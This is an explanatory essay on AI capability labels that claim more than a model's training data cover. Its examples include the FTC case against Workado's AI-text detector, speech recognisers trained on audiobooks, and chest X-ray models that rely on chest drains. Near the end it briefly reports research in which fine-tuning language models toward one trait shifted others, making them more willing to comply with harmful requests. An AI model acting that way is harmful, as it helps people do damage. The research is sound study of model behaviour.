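# When a capability label overstates what the training distribution covered

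## What a capability label claims and what training data cover

A capability label is the name under which someone presents an AI model or a test, such as "AI content detector", "deception detector" or "safety classifier". These names are broad, but the model's training data can be much narrower. A detector of machine-written text may have been trained only on scientific abstracts, a lie detector on one kind of lie, and a speech recogniser on people reading novels aloud. It is then unclear whether the model works on everything else its name suggests. A published accuracy figure often does not answer this question, because developers usually draw their test examples from the same source as their training examples.

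### How a classifier learns its task

Most of the systems at issue are classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. Developers train a modern classifier on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They attach the right answer (the label) to each example and run a training algorithm that compares the model's answers with the labels. Where the two differ, the algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts act on one another. The trained model responds to whatever patterns happened to separate the categories in those examples. Developers then measure its performance on a test set, which they kept out of training.

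Few developers now train a model from scratch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, a developer feeds a model billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, and the model learns general features of that material. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the same model further on a specific and usually far smaller dataset, such as a collection of radiological images. A detector built this way may have a base model trained on text from across the internet, while every example labeled "human" or "machine" came from a single genre. US regulators made roughly this complaint about Workado's AI-text detector.

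### Claimed scope, training coverage and test coverage

The *claimed scope* of a label is the full range of inputs and conditions that a reasonable reader would expect it to cover. (How broadly a reader may fairly interpret a label is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it is supposed to measure.) *Training coverage* is the part of the claimed scope that appears in the data used to train the model on the task. *Test coverage* is the part that appears in the data used to compute the reported score. The *coverage gap* is the part of the claimed scope that is missing from the training data. A *subtype* is any distinguishable kind of case within the claimed scope, such as a language, genre, or accent.

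A speech recogniser's label can claim more than its training data cover. Someone who buys an "English speech recogniser" expects it to handle phone calls, meetings and talk across a kitchen, but LibriSpeech, long a central dataset in the field, consists of audiobooks. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, compares that model, which learned from a broad mixture of audio, with wav2vec 2.0, which learned to transcribe from LibriSpeech. The comparison uses word error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra words per hundred spoken.

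| Kind of speech in the test | wav2vec 2.0, trained on audiobooks | Whisper, trained broadly |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks (LibriSpeech, clean) | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| TED talks | 10.5% | 4.0% |
| European Parliament speeches | 17.9% | 7.3% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 28.3% | 13.8% |
| Meetings, close microphones | 37.0% | 16.9% |
| Distant speech in noisy homes | 65.8% | 25.5% |
| Average of 13 test sets other than the first | 29.3% | 12.8% |

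A customer who saw only the first row could not tell the two products apart. The score measures performance only within test coverage. When test coverage lies wholly inside training coverage, the test contains no item from the coverage gap, so the score would be the same whether the model handled the gap perfectly or failed on all of it. More audiobooks in the test would make the figure for audiobooks more precise. Only test items from outside training coverage can show generalisation, meaning correct performance on kinds of input absent from the training data.

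Lones (2021), in *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls*, gives the same warning using photographs as an example. If a researcher takes all the training and test pictures outdoors on a sunny day, the test cannot represent other weather. Similarly, if the researcher uses a single camera for both sets, the model may learn quirks of that camera, and the test set will not show it.

Specialists were also misled by the audiobook score. In 2015, Deep Speech 2 reached a word error rate of 5.3% on clean LibriSpeech, against 5.8% for people, and later systems got down to 1.4%. Yet models that had trained on LibriSpeech and matched a human listener there made roughly twice as many errors as that listener on other recordings. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* attributes this gap to the models' training on similar recordings. The human had not studied thousands of such clips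 beforehand, so only the human score measured generalisation.

Speech recognisers can now be tested more broadly, but a test that covers many genres may still cover few accents. The ranking described in *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) averages error rates on short English clips from eight test sets, including meetings, earnings calls and parliamentary speeches. By March 2026 the best system had an error rate of 5.42%. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026) presents new recordings of role-played service calls in fourteen English accents. On these calls, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, which has a 5.76% error rate on the leaderboard, had error rates of 5.0% for General American speech, 10.9% for Singaporean and 11.1% for Scottish. These figures are rough because each accent has only ten to sixteen speakers. They also cannot establish a coverage gap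 by themselves, since developers of such models often do not fully disclose their training data.

### Which training stage has to cover the claimed scope

For a fine-tuned model, training coverage refers to the fine-tuning data, because those data taught the task. This definition may seem too strict, since a base model that was trained on blogs, recipes and court rulings might be able to apply a distinction it learned during fine-tuning on scientific abstracts to all of them.

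*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) distinguishes two sources of failure in image classifiers. One is novelty, as when the fine-tuning photos of cats and dogs were all taken in daytime and users send photos taken at night. The other is bias. If 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning photos are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, the model relies on the background and makes mistakes when the pattern reverses, even though the fine-tuning data included photos of every kind it sees.

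They proved why pretraining should help with novelty and not with bias in a simple case, logistic regression, where the model is a list of weights *w*. Suppose the fine-tuning inputs vary only along certain directions, which together form a subspace *W*. Training that starts from the pretrained weights then ends at

final weights = (a part inside *W*, fixed by the fine-tuning data) + (the part of the pretrained weights perpendicular to *W*).

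Only the first term matters on inputs that resemble the fine-tuning data, so pretraining doesn't affect how the model treats them. The pretrained part matters when inputs vary in ways that the fine-tuning data never did.

Experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fitted the theory. When the researchers turned the test images upside down or gave them tints absent from training, pretrained models clearly exceeded the accuracy predicted from models trained from scratch that did equally well on ordinary test images. When the tint was correlated with the right answer in training but not in the test, the advantage was close to zero. Greater size did not produce a large advantage either. On ImageNet-V2, a test set that closely resembles the original, the best of 55 pretrained models exceeded the predicted accuracy by only 1.80 percentage points. In a separate test on hair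 colour, fine-tuning on 64 carefully balanced photos produced a more robust classifier than fine-tuning on all of CelebA, a large but biased set of faces.

A broad base model is a reason to hope that a detector will generalise across its coverage gap, but it is a poor substitute for testing. A detector fine-tuned on abstracts has seen no labelled recipes, and it may have learned a feature that separates human from machine text only in abstracts. The experiments used images and did not test whether text detectors behave the same way, though this is plausible. Either the fine-tuning data must cover the claimed scope, or someone must test the model on the part the data leave out.

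Whisper has no separate task dataset of this sort because its broad training data already pair audio with transcripts. The amount of data still matters, since across languages its error rate halved for roughly every sixteenfold increase in training audio.

### Accuracy in use

What a user experiences depends on the mixture of cases that the user brings:

accuracy in use = Σ (share of subtype) × (accuracy on subtype), summed over all subtypes.

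Whisper was tested on identifying the language of recordings in 102 languages, 20 of which were absent from its training data. It was right 80.3% of the time on the other 82, but could not identify the missing 20 because they were not among its possible outputs. Weighting the languages equally gives an expected accuracy of (82/102 × 80.3%) + (20/102 × 0%) = 64.6%, close to the measured 64.5%. The score would have been 80.3% if the test had included only the covered languages.

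Overall accuracy depends as much on each group's share of the data as on the accuracy for each group. The same weighted sum gives the overall error rate if the shares are measured in words. At the rates Beck and colleagues measured, Qwen3-ASR 1.7B would have an error rate of about 5.6% in a call centre with 90% General American and 10% Scottish speech. If the proportions were reversed, the same model's error rate would be about 10.5%.

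For subtypes that nobody has tested, the formula gives only bounds. Suppose the test covers 60% of what users will submit, in realistic proportions, and accuracy there is 98%. Those cases contribute 58.8 percentage points, and the remaining 40% can add anything from 0 to 40 more, so accuracy in use is between 58.8% and 98.8%. Anyone who advertises 98% is in effect assuming that accuracy is about the same on the untested cases as on the tested ones.

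An average can hide a model's failures on a small subtype even when the test includes that subtype. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) re-examined a model that finds hip fractures on X-rays. The model caught 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. If it had missed all 38, it would still have caught about 93% overall.

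*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets in which training and test conditions differ, treats data as a weighted mixture of domains whose weights change between training and testing. A coverage gap is then a domain with zero weight in training and some weight in use. Such gaps do not always hurt performance, and an appendix lists shifts that caused no drop, including one in judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews across product categories. The researchers chose the ten datasets because performance dropped on them, so the collection cannot show how often gaps hurt. A coverage gap therefore means that evidence is missing for that domain, and a claim that the model fails there needs its own test.

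### False positives, false negatives and AUC

A detector can flag something innocent, such as an honest student's essay (a false positive), or miss a real case (a false negative). A single accuracy figure combines both kinds of error and can make a useless model look good. Lones notes that if 90% of cases belong to one category, a program that always names that category is 90% accurate.

Most classifiers produce a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system raises a flag. A higher threshold means fewer false positives and more false negatives. Google's *Classification*, a lesson on these measures, describes a spam filter for an office where losing a critical email is worse than letting some spam through. The operator of that filter should accept more false negatives.

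Researchers often report AUC (area under the curve), which does not depend on the classifier's decision threshold. It is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

A high AUC does not guarantee that one threshold will work for every subtype. Imagine a detector that scores human-written abstracts from 0.1 to 0.3 and machine-written ones from 0.6 to 0.9, so its developer sets the threshold at 0.5. On advertising copy, it scores human texts from 0.55 to 0.7 and machine texts from 0.8 to 0.95. The AUC is 1.0 within each genre, but the detector flags every human-written advertisement as machine-written.

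### Leakage, fraud and plain low accuracy

Three other faults can also make a label look better than the product, and each calls for a different check.

Test leakage occurs when test items, or information about them, reach the training process. It is common; *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) found it across 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, also counts test data that differ from the population of interest as leakage, which would include many narrow tests. The narrower sense is more useful here because the two problems have different remedies. A fresh sample from the same source will expose a leaked test, since the score falls, but it will not close a coverage gap. *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (International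 Medical Device Regulators Forum, 2025) sets two separate requirements: that training and test data represent the intended patients, and that they be independent of each other. Meeting the second does not ensure the first, since a developer can draw independent training and test sets from one narrow group of patients.

Fraud depends on what the seller knew or made up. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes ScaleFactor, a start-up that advertised accounting software while dozens of human accountants did most of the work. The paper separately classifies the sale of a product for a purpose that the seller knows it cannot reliably serve. A coverage gap is a fact about data and can arise without dishonesty, for instance when a marketing team shortens a careful description to two words. An honest seller may still be legally liable, because the US Federal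 Trade Commission, as the paper points out, must prove only that a claim is misleading, not that the seller intended to deceive.

Plain low accuracy means poor performance on cases that the training data did contain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a model to separate normal from abnormal X-rays of limbs and joints. The model's AUC was only 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, which was present in 43% of the abnormal cases, but 0.98 for metal hardware, which was present in 11%. Hardware is easy to see, while the signs of joint disease are faint. Only 60% of the joint disease cases were originally labeled abnormal, so adding more X-rays with the same faulty labels would have been unlikely to fix the problem.

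## Two documented cases: an AI-text detector and a collapsed-lung detector

Workado, an Arizona company formerly named Content at Scale AI, sells software for producing marketing copy. Its AI Content Detector colours each sentence of a submitted text green, orange or red, with red meaning that a machine probably wrote it. Workado aimed the tool mainly at marketers and other writers, who could use it to find and rewrite sentences that sounded "robotic". Limited use was free on the company's website, and a subscription for unlimited use cost $49 a month from September 2023 to August 2024.

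In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that Workado had no adequate basis for the accuracy it advertised. Its *Complaint*, issued that August, quotes the advertisements and traces the product's model to its origin.

| | Workado's advertisements | The FTC's allegations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.3%, or simply "98%" | Workado took this figure from tests on academic text. The best result on other text was 74.5% |
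| Training data | Blog posts, Wikipedia, essays "and more" | Research abstracts only, half by people and half by ChatGPT |
| AI programs covered | ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard | The training data contained machine text from ChatGPT alone |
| Testing | None described | Workado ran no tests on marketing copy or on text from the other programs |

Workado settled these allegations under the FTC's *Decision and Order* (2025) without admitting or denying them, so no court has examined the evidence. However, the model is public, and its developers' documentation supports the account of where it came from.

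The quoted advertisements give the accuracy figure without any restriction, though none promises accuracy on every kind of text. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) describes them as claiming over 98 percent accuracy "across all types of text", which seems a fair reading. Workado was selling to people who write advertising copy, and it warned them on its website that text which reads as machine-written could hurt search rankings and essay grades.

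### What the model's developers had already published

Two students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Nicolai Thorer Sivesind and Andreas Bentzen Winje, built the model for a bachelor's thesis on detecting machine-generated text in academia, and Workado did not fine-tune it. The students started from RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, and named the result RoBERTa-academic-detector. Its model card (the description published alongside a model) on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists twelve detectors of three types: "wiki", "academic" and "mixed". The students trained the academic detectors on 20,000 research abstracts. The card labels these detectors' scores "in-domain", meaning the test texts were of the same kind as the training texts. According to the FTC, the students also tested the model on non-academic text and posted the results online.

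So the original capability label was accurate. The word "academic" disappeared when Workado put the model into a product with a broader name. Workado was already offering that product by November 2022, and the students didn't publish *roberta-academic-detector* (andreas122001, 2023) until the following spring. Some other model must have run the product at first, and customers would have seen the same name on the website before and after the change.

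The card also helps show whether the narrow training data caused the poor results elsewhere, which the FTC did not need to determine. The students fine-tuned a second RoBERTa model, with the same settings, on the introductions of Wikipedia articles, and it was 99.8% accurate on text of that kind. These introductions are the only non-academic texts that the card mentions. If they were also the non-academic test in the FTC's account, then the second model scored 99.8% on the same kind of text where the first scored 74.5%, and the two models differed mainly in their fine-tuning data. That would be close to a controlled experiment, and it would count against the explanation that non-academic text is simply harder to classify. It would also be evidence from text that a general-purpose base model does not by itself close a coverage gap.

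The machine-written half of the Wikipedia set came from GPT-3, an older model than ChatGPT, so both the genre and the generator changed. Either could have caused most of the drop.

Workado could have chosen one of the mixed detectors, which the students had trained on both abstracts and Wikipedia introductions. The mention of Wikipedia would then have been true, but the training data would still have lacked blog posts, advertising copy, and any text written by Claude, Bard or GPT-4.

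### How accurate the detector was outside academic text

When the FTC announced the proposed settlement in April 2025, it confused two of the figures. It gave the detector's accuracy on general-purpose content as 53%, and the director of its consumer protection bureau said the product "did no better than a coin toss". In the complaint, 53.2% is the share of machine-written text that the detector caught, and its accuracy on human and machine text together is 74.5%.

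The difference matters because it shows which way the model failed. Suppose that both figures come from the same test, and that half of its texts were human-written, as in the students' training data. Then

74.5% = ½ × 53.2% + ½ × (share of human texts passed as human),

which puts the last term at 95.8%. The detector would have wrongly flagged about 4% of human-written texts. The model card allows a similar calculation for research abstracts, where the model caught 99.7% of machine-written texts and wrongly flagged about 3% of human ones. Outside its training coverage, then, the model made few additional false accusations but missed nearly half of the machine-written text. A coin toss would have flagged half of the human texts as well.

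This does not fit the harms at the start of the FTC's complaint, in which a student is wrongly accused of cheating and an editor rejects a journalist's article. Those are false positives, which on these figures were about as common outside academic writing as within it. The people most at risk were those who took a green result as proof that a person had written the text. The detector also worked badly for marketers who submitted their own AI-written drafts to see whether a detector would catch them. All of their texts were machine-written, so for them accuracy really was 53.2%, and the complaint applies the coin-toss comparison to this group.

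The weighted sum for accuracy in use gives a figure for a broader group of customers. As an invented illustration, take a customer who submits 10% academic and 90% other text, each of it half machine-written:

0.10 × 98.3% + 0.90 × 74.5% = 76.9%.

So a buyer who expected about one error in sixty texts would get nearly one in four. A different mix of human and machine-written texts can hide the problem. If only a tenth of the non-academic texts that reach an editor are machine-written, the detector is right 0.10 × 53.2% + 0.90 × 95.8% = 91.5% of the time. The editor might be satisfied with that, although the detector still misses nearly half of the machine-written ones.

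All of these calculations use the result for non-academic text in the students' tests, which was probably Wikipedia. Accuracy on marketing copy, the main use that Workado advertised, is unknown and could be higher or lower. The FTC did not have to determine it, because the FTC alleged in its single count that the 98% claim was false or misleading, *or* that Workado could not substantiate the claim when it made it. A coverage gap is enough to show that the claim was unsubstantiated, whatever the true figure is.

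### The terms of the settlement

The FTC commissioners approved the final order 3-0 in August 2025, after considering two public comments. According to the FTC's summary, Workado may make claims about how well its products detect AI-made content only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement, and file a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years. The version the FTC released for comment runs for 20 years and contains no fine or refund. A later violation can cost up to $53,088.

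The order requires Workado to have sufficient and timely evidence whenever it repeats a claim. The company would need new tests if the old ones had gone out of date, but it doesn't have to improve the product, and it could also stop quoting figures. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, read the order as stricter than it is, reporting that Workado must repeat its tests and update its software every time it advertises.

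The record-keeping clause comes closest to addressing coverage. For any test that supports a claim, Workado must keep records of where the test data came from, how they were distributed, and how it kept them separate from the training data. It must also record why the test data suit "the expected use cases". Anyone assembling these records for the 98.3% figure would have noticed that every test text was a research abstract. The clause does not require Workado to describe the training data itself, and Workado need not publish any of these records.

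One commenter, the US research and advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025), supported the order but wanted Workado to submit its algorithms to independent testing before making any claim about them, since ordinary customers cannot check such claims. The FTC's summary of the final terms includes no such requirement. The testers' independence alone would not have helped here, because Workado already had outside results from the students and used the ones for academic text.

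### Training data in two other FTC complaints

The FTC's charge against Workado concerns accuracy, and the false statement about training data appears only among the facts. Its *Complaint* against IntelliVision, a maker of facial recognition software, charges the company with misdescribing its training data. IntelliVision advertised "zero gender or racial bias through model training with millions of faces" from around the world. The FTC alleges that it had pictures of about 100,000 people and used software to generate variants of them. Such variants add images but no new people, so they cannot supply a group missing from the data. The complaint does not give the ethnic make-up of the 100,000 people, so it shows that the number was inflated but not what gaps in coverage the data had, if any. It also cites tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which the error rates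 of IntelliVision's algorithms differed by sex and region of birth. IntelliVision, too, settled the charges.

DoNotPay sold a subscription to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In its January 2025 *Complaint*, the FTC alleges that none of the technologies behind the service had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of US law, or on examples of applying that law to facts. The charges concern what the service could do. The training data are a supporting detail, and the complaint puts as much weight on the company's failure to test its documents or have lawyers check them. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, according to the FTC.

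In December 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against the AI company Rytr, stating that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened innovation. It objected to condemning a tool because someone might misuse it. That reasoning would not obviously protect a seller who advertises an accuracy figure without evidence.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Anyone who read the full name of the students' model could have seen that Workado's label was too broad. In a second well-documented case, a radiologist had to look at the images to find the missing information, because no name or description included it.

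A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, caused by air leaking into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors commonly treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. The condition can be fatal if untreated but is usually harmless once treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined a model that labels chest X-rays with 14 conditions, including pneumothorax. Another researcher had built it to reproduce a well-known system, using CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed showed no drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set for drains and found them in about 80%. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

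They call this *hidden stratification*, where a category contains distinct, unlabelled groups of cases and the model performs much worse on some of them. The drain is a particularly bad example because doctors insert it after finding the collapsed lung, so an alert adds little for patients who have one. A hospital would want such a tool mainly for patients whose collapsed lung nobody has noticed yet. Almost none of them will have a drain, so the relevant score for that use is 0.77. The model's alerts were also correct less often for patients without drains (60%) than for those with them (90%).

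The three AUCs are not exactly consistent. If all of them used the same healthy images for comparison, the overall figure would be the weighted average of the other two, 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77 = 0.91. The paper does not explain the difference, but the comparison images probably varied. Others have also found the gap between the groups, so the evidence for it does not depend on this one calculation.

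Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, trained new models on CheXpert, a different public collection. Two data science students without medical training labelled the drains. The researchers tested the models on both collections. Each test used equal numbers of images with and without pneumothorax, and the researchers varied only whether the pneumothorax cases had drains.

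| Training images → test images | Mixed cases | With drain | Without drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXR14 → CXR14 (Oakden-Rayner and colleagues) | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert → CheXpert (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| CheXpert → CXR14 (Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

The mixed test in the last two rows had equal numbers of cases with and without drains, so its overall scores are close to the average of the two groups. The bottom right figure is the most worrying for a hospital that buys a model from elsewhere, because it covers the cases that matter most, with new equipment and new patients.

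More training data of the same kind narrowed the gap only slightly. When Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues increased the training set from 4,000 images to 24,000, the AUC on CheXpert rose from 0.70 to 0.77 for cases without drains and from 0.80 to 0.85 for cases with drains, so the gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.08.

This is a different fault from Workado's. The training images very likely included untreated patients, since a fifth of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had no drain, so there was probably no coverage gap in the strict sense. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' distinction applies here: the academic detector was given new kinds of text, whereas the X-ray model learned from biased data, in which the drain was an easy clue that usually indicated the right answer. A reviewer who checked only whether the training data contained untreated cases would have missed this problem.

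### Are cases without a drain just harder?

The gap may have another explanation. Doctors may leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a drain, and small ones are harder to see, so a model that had learned nothing about drains might still do worse on patients without them.

A November 2025 study helps to separate the two explanations because it compares cases of similar size. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues tested eight foundation models, which are large models pretrained on broad collections of images for many uses. Six had learned from medical images. The researchers first trained only a simple classifier on top of each frozen model, then repeated the test after fine-tuning the whole model. They used 4,758 chest X-rays, half of them with a pneumothorax.

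In their data, a chest tube was present in 74% of the images with a pneumothorax and in 11% of the others. A program that relied only on whether a tube was present would have classified 81% of the images correctly.

For the smallest quarter of the pneumothoraces, the frozen models scored 0.84 to 0.97 when a tube was present and 0.44 to 0.58 when it was absent. Fine-tuning raised the best score without a tube to 0.72, and the next best was 0.59. Most of the other models did not improve. Over cases of all sizes, the same frozen models had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.96, which would not have shown a buyer the problem.

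Li and colleagues' scores for cases without a tube are probably sensitivities, the share of real cases that a model catches. The text and charts label them that way, although one table caption labels them AUCs. Only 138 of the small cases had no tube, and the researchers split them over five rounds of testing. The reported values look like whole numbers of cases out of about 28 (0.483, for example, is 14 out of 29). The paper describes these scores as no better than random guessing, which would be right for AUCs. But a model that catches half of these patients while flagging few healthy ones does better than chance, though it still misses half of the patients for whom it would be most useful. With so few cases, the exact figures are uncertain.

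The best evidence against the "harder cases" explanation comes from a second task, in which the models had to outline the collapsed area. Li and colleagues scored each outline from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the correct area. Most models did slightly better on small cases without a tube than on those with one, though they should have done worse if the cases without a tube were simply harder to see. The top model, which the researchers had trained from scratch for comparison, scored 0.31 without a tube and 0.25 with one. All of the outlines were poor. A tube helps a model guess whether a lung has collapsed but is of little use for finding where, so these results are what one would expect if the classifiers relied on the tube. Difficulty may still account for part of the gap in the two earlier studies, which did not sort their cases by size.

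### How a hidden subtype can come to light

The bias toward treated patients was unintentional. In both CXR14 and CheXpert, software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and a report on a patient with a chest drain still mentions the pneumothorax. Patients in treatment dominate the category, possibly because they are likely to have several X-rays. The label "pneumothorax" was correct for each of these images, so the problem is visible only when one looks at what sort of patient the typical image shows.

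Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list the important subtypes in advance and label the test data for them, which works only for subtypes they think of. They can also look for a pattern in the model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, although a rare subtype may produce too few errors to notice. Or they can run a program that sorts the images into clusters using the model's internal features, then compare the clusters' error rates. This worked fairly well on the pneumothorax images, even without drain labels. Drains were present in 84% of the images in the cluster with few errors and 17% of those in the cluster with many. The same method found no useful division in the X-rays of limbs and joints.

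All three need the test images and the model's outputs, and the last also needs access to the model's internals. A customer who has only the product name and an AUC has none of these. Workado's customers were somewhat better placed because the relevant documents were public, but they would have had to know which model the company was using.

### How common such cases are

Cases like these show that a broad label can hide narrow or lopsided training data, and how this happened. They are poor evidence of how often it happens, because people selected them for their failures. The FTC brings complaints against companies it believes have broken the law, and it has no reason to publish a complaint about a detector that worked on blog posts. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues looked for hidden groups where they expected to find them, and they call the chest-drain example "quite extreme".

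A longer list of disappointing products would not solve this. EPIC mentions several in its comment on the Workado order, including a hospital sepsis-prediction algorithm that missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis in a later study of 27,000 patients. EPIC does not say what the algorithm's training data contained, so the failure could equally be plain low accuracy. To estimate a rate, someone would have to choose a set of products or tests without knowing how well they performed, and then find out how much of each one's claimed scope the training data covered.

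## Theory: when narrow training supports a broad name

A buyer often knows only a detector's name and roughly what data its developers trained it on. The failures of other products are a poor guide to this one, so it matters how much the buyer can infer from the name and the data alone.

Let *C* be the claimed scope of the label and *S* the part of it that the training data covered. The argument against a broad label has five steps:

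1. A reasonable reader takes the label to mean that the system works on all of *C*.
2. The data that taught the system its task came only from *S*.
3. The developers measured the reported score on *S* as well.
4. A good score on *S* does not guarantee a good score on the rest of *C*.
5. Therefore, nobody has established how well the system works on the rest of *C*.

The argument from narrow training to doubts about the product needs the third step. If Workado had run its detector on a few thousand blog posts and advertisements and published the results, customers would have known how it performed on such text, however narrow its training was.

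The conclusion does not rule out that the system is 99% accurate on the rest of *C*, but the FTC's case against Workado did not require a stronger conclusion.

### Why it does not follow that the system fails

Models do not generally perform badly on kinds of input absent from their training. The Amazon review classifiers, for example, worked reasonably well on new product categories. Narrow training alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the system *fails* on the rest of *C*.

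Narrow training can also change behaviour well outside its coverage. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, pushed three language models toward one trait at a time, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured 24 traits. One of their methods was fine-tuning on 50 example answers. Across all methods, the other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the targeted one. For example, fine-tuning for cooperation also made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

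These experiments measured chatbot behavior, not detector accuracy. They show that training on *S* can affect the rest of *C*, but the effect may be good or bad and is hard to foresee. Hunter and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast the side effects of fine-tuning from a description of the experiment. Its best forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.35 with the results, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Running the same fine-tuning on other models gave much better predictions (0.71). A reviewer who reads about a detector's training data and declares that it must fail elsewhere, or a seller who declares that it will work, is making a similar forecast without a test.

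### Three older warnings about names

McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, mocked AI researchers for using "wishful mnemonics", naming parts of their programs after the abilities they hoped to create. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what still needs to be shown. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 instead, then seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

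The same exercise works on products. If Workado's AI Content Detector were called G0034, its customers would see a language model fine-tuned on research abstracts that scored 98.3% on academic text. That evidence justifies some name, but the exercise does not show how broad the name may be. McDermott was writing about programs with hand-written rules, so the question of how far a skill extends beyond its training examples did not arise.

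The *jingle fallacy* is psychologists' term for assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. Truman Lee Kelley discussed it in a 1927 book on educational measurement. In 1994 Herbert Marsh found an example in two questionnaires about motivation in sport. Both had a scale called "competition", but one measured orientation toward performance and the other measured orientation toward the task itself. A buyer who compares two "deception detectors" by their scores may be making this mistake, and so may a customer who relies on old reviews of a product after the company has replaced the model behind it. But the fallacy involves confusing two things, whereas a coverage gap can exist with a single detector and a single test.

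*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), by the psychologist Samuel Messick, addresses a problem close to that of narrow training data. Messick uses *construct underrepresentation* for a test that is too narrow to cover important parts of the concept. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that the scores also reflect something other than the concept. For instance, stray clues in the questions may let people answer correctly without having the ability, much as a chest drain on an X-ray indicates a collapsed lung.

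Messick also argued that validity belongs to the meaning of the scores, not to the test itself. On this view, the two students' test of their academic detector was valid for the claim they made, but invalid when Workado used the result to describe the detector's accuracy on text in general.

Construct underrepresentation is a gap in what a test covers, and training data can be broader or narrower than the test. If developers had tested Whisper only on audiobooks, the test would have underrepresented English speech, although the training data did not. A broad test of a narrowly trained model has no such gap, even though the training data does.

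### Several rules can fit the same data

A good score on *S* doesn't guarantee a good score on the rest of *C*. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives a toy example in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer matched category, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to classify by position instead of shape.

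At least three rules would have worked on the original pictures: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No one could tell from the training data alone which rule the researchers intended. People know to judge by shape because they know what "star" means, but to the training algorithm the word is only a code for one of two categories.

Geirhos and colleagues call a rule a *shortcut* if it works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) has a more formal definition. If *f* is the intended rule and *X* is the set of training inputs, a shortcut is a rule *r* such that

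*r*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *X*, and *r* has a shorter description than *f*.

Suppose the intended rule accepts a string only if it consists of some number of zeros followed by the same number of ones. If the zeros come first in every training string, a program can ignore the order and compare the two counts. This simpler rule makes no mistakes in training, but it wrongly accepts 1100. A preference for simple rules usually helps a learner on new data of the same kind, but here it favours the rule that ignores order.

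Shortcuts also occur in practice. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia classifier that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates than others.

Language models can make similar mistakes. When asked whether 5+8=13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said it was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) attributes such behaviour to the way developers combine separate training datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, such as correcting a mistaken user. If the examples in a dataset share a style of question, the model may learn to respond to that style. The paper traces failures in Tülu 3, an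 open model with published training data, back to that data, but its explanation for Haiku is an inference. It also notes that these datasets show a behaviour but rarely "the full boundary of when" it should occur.

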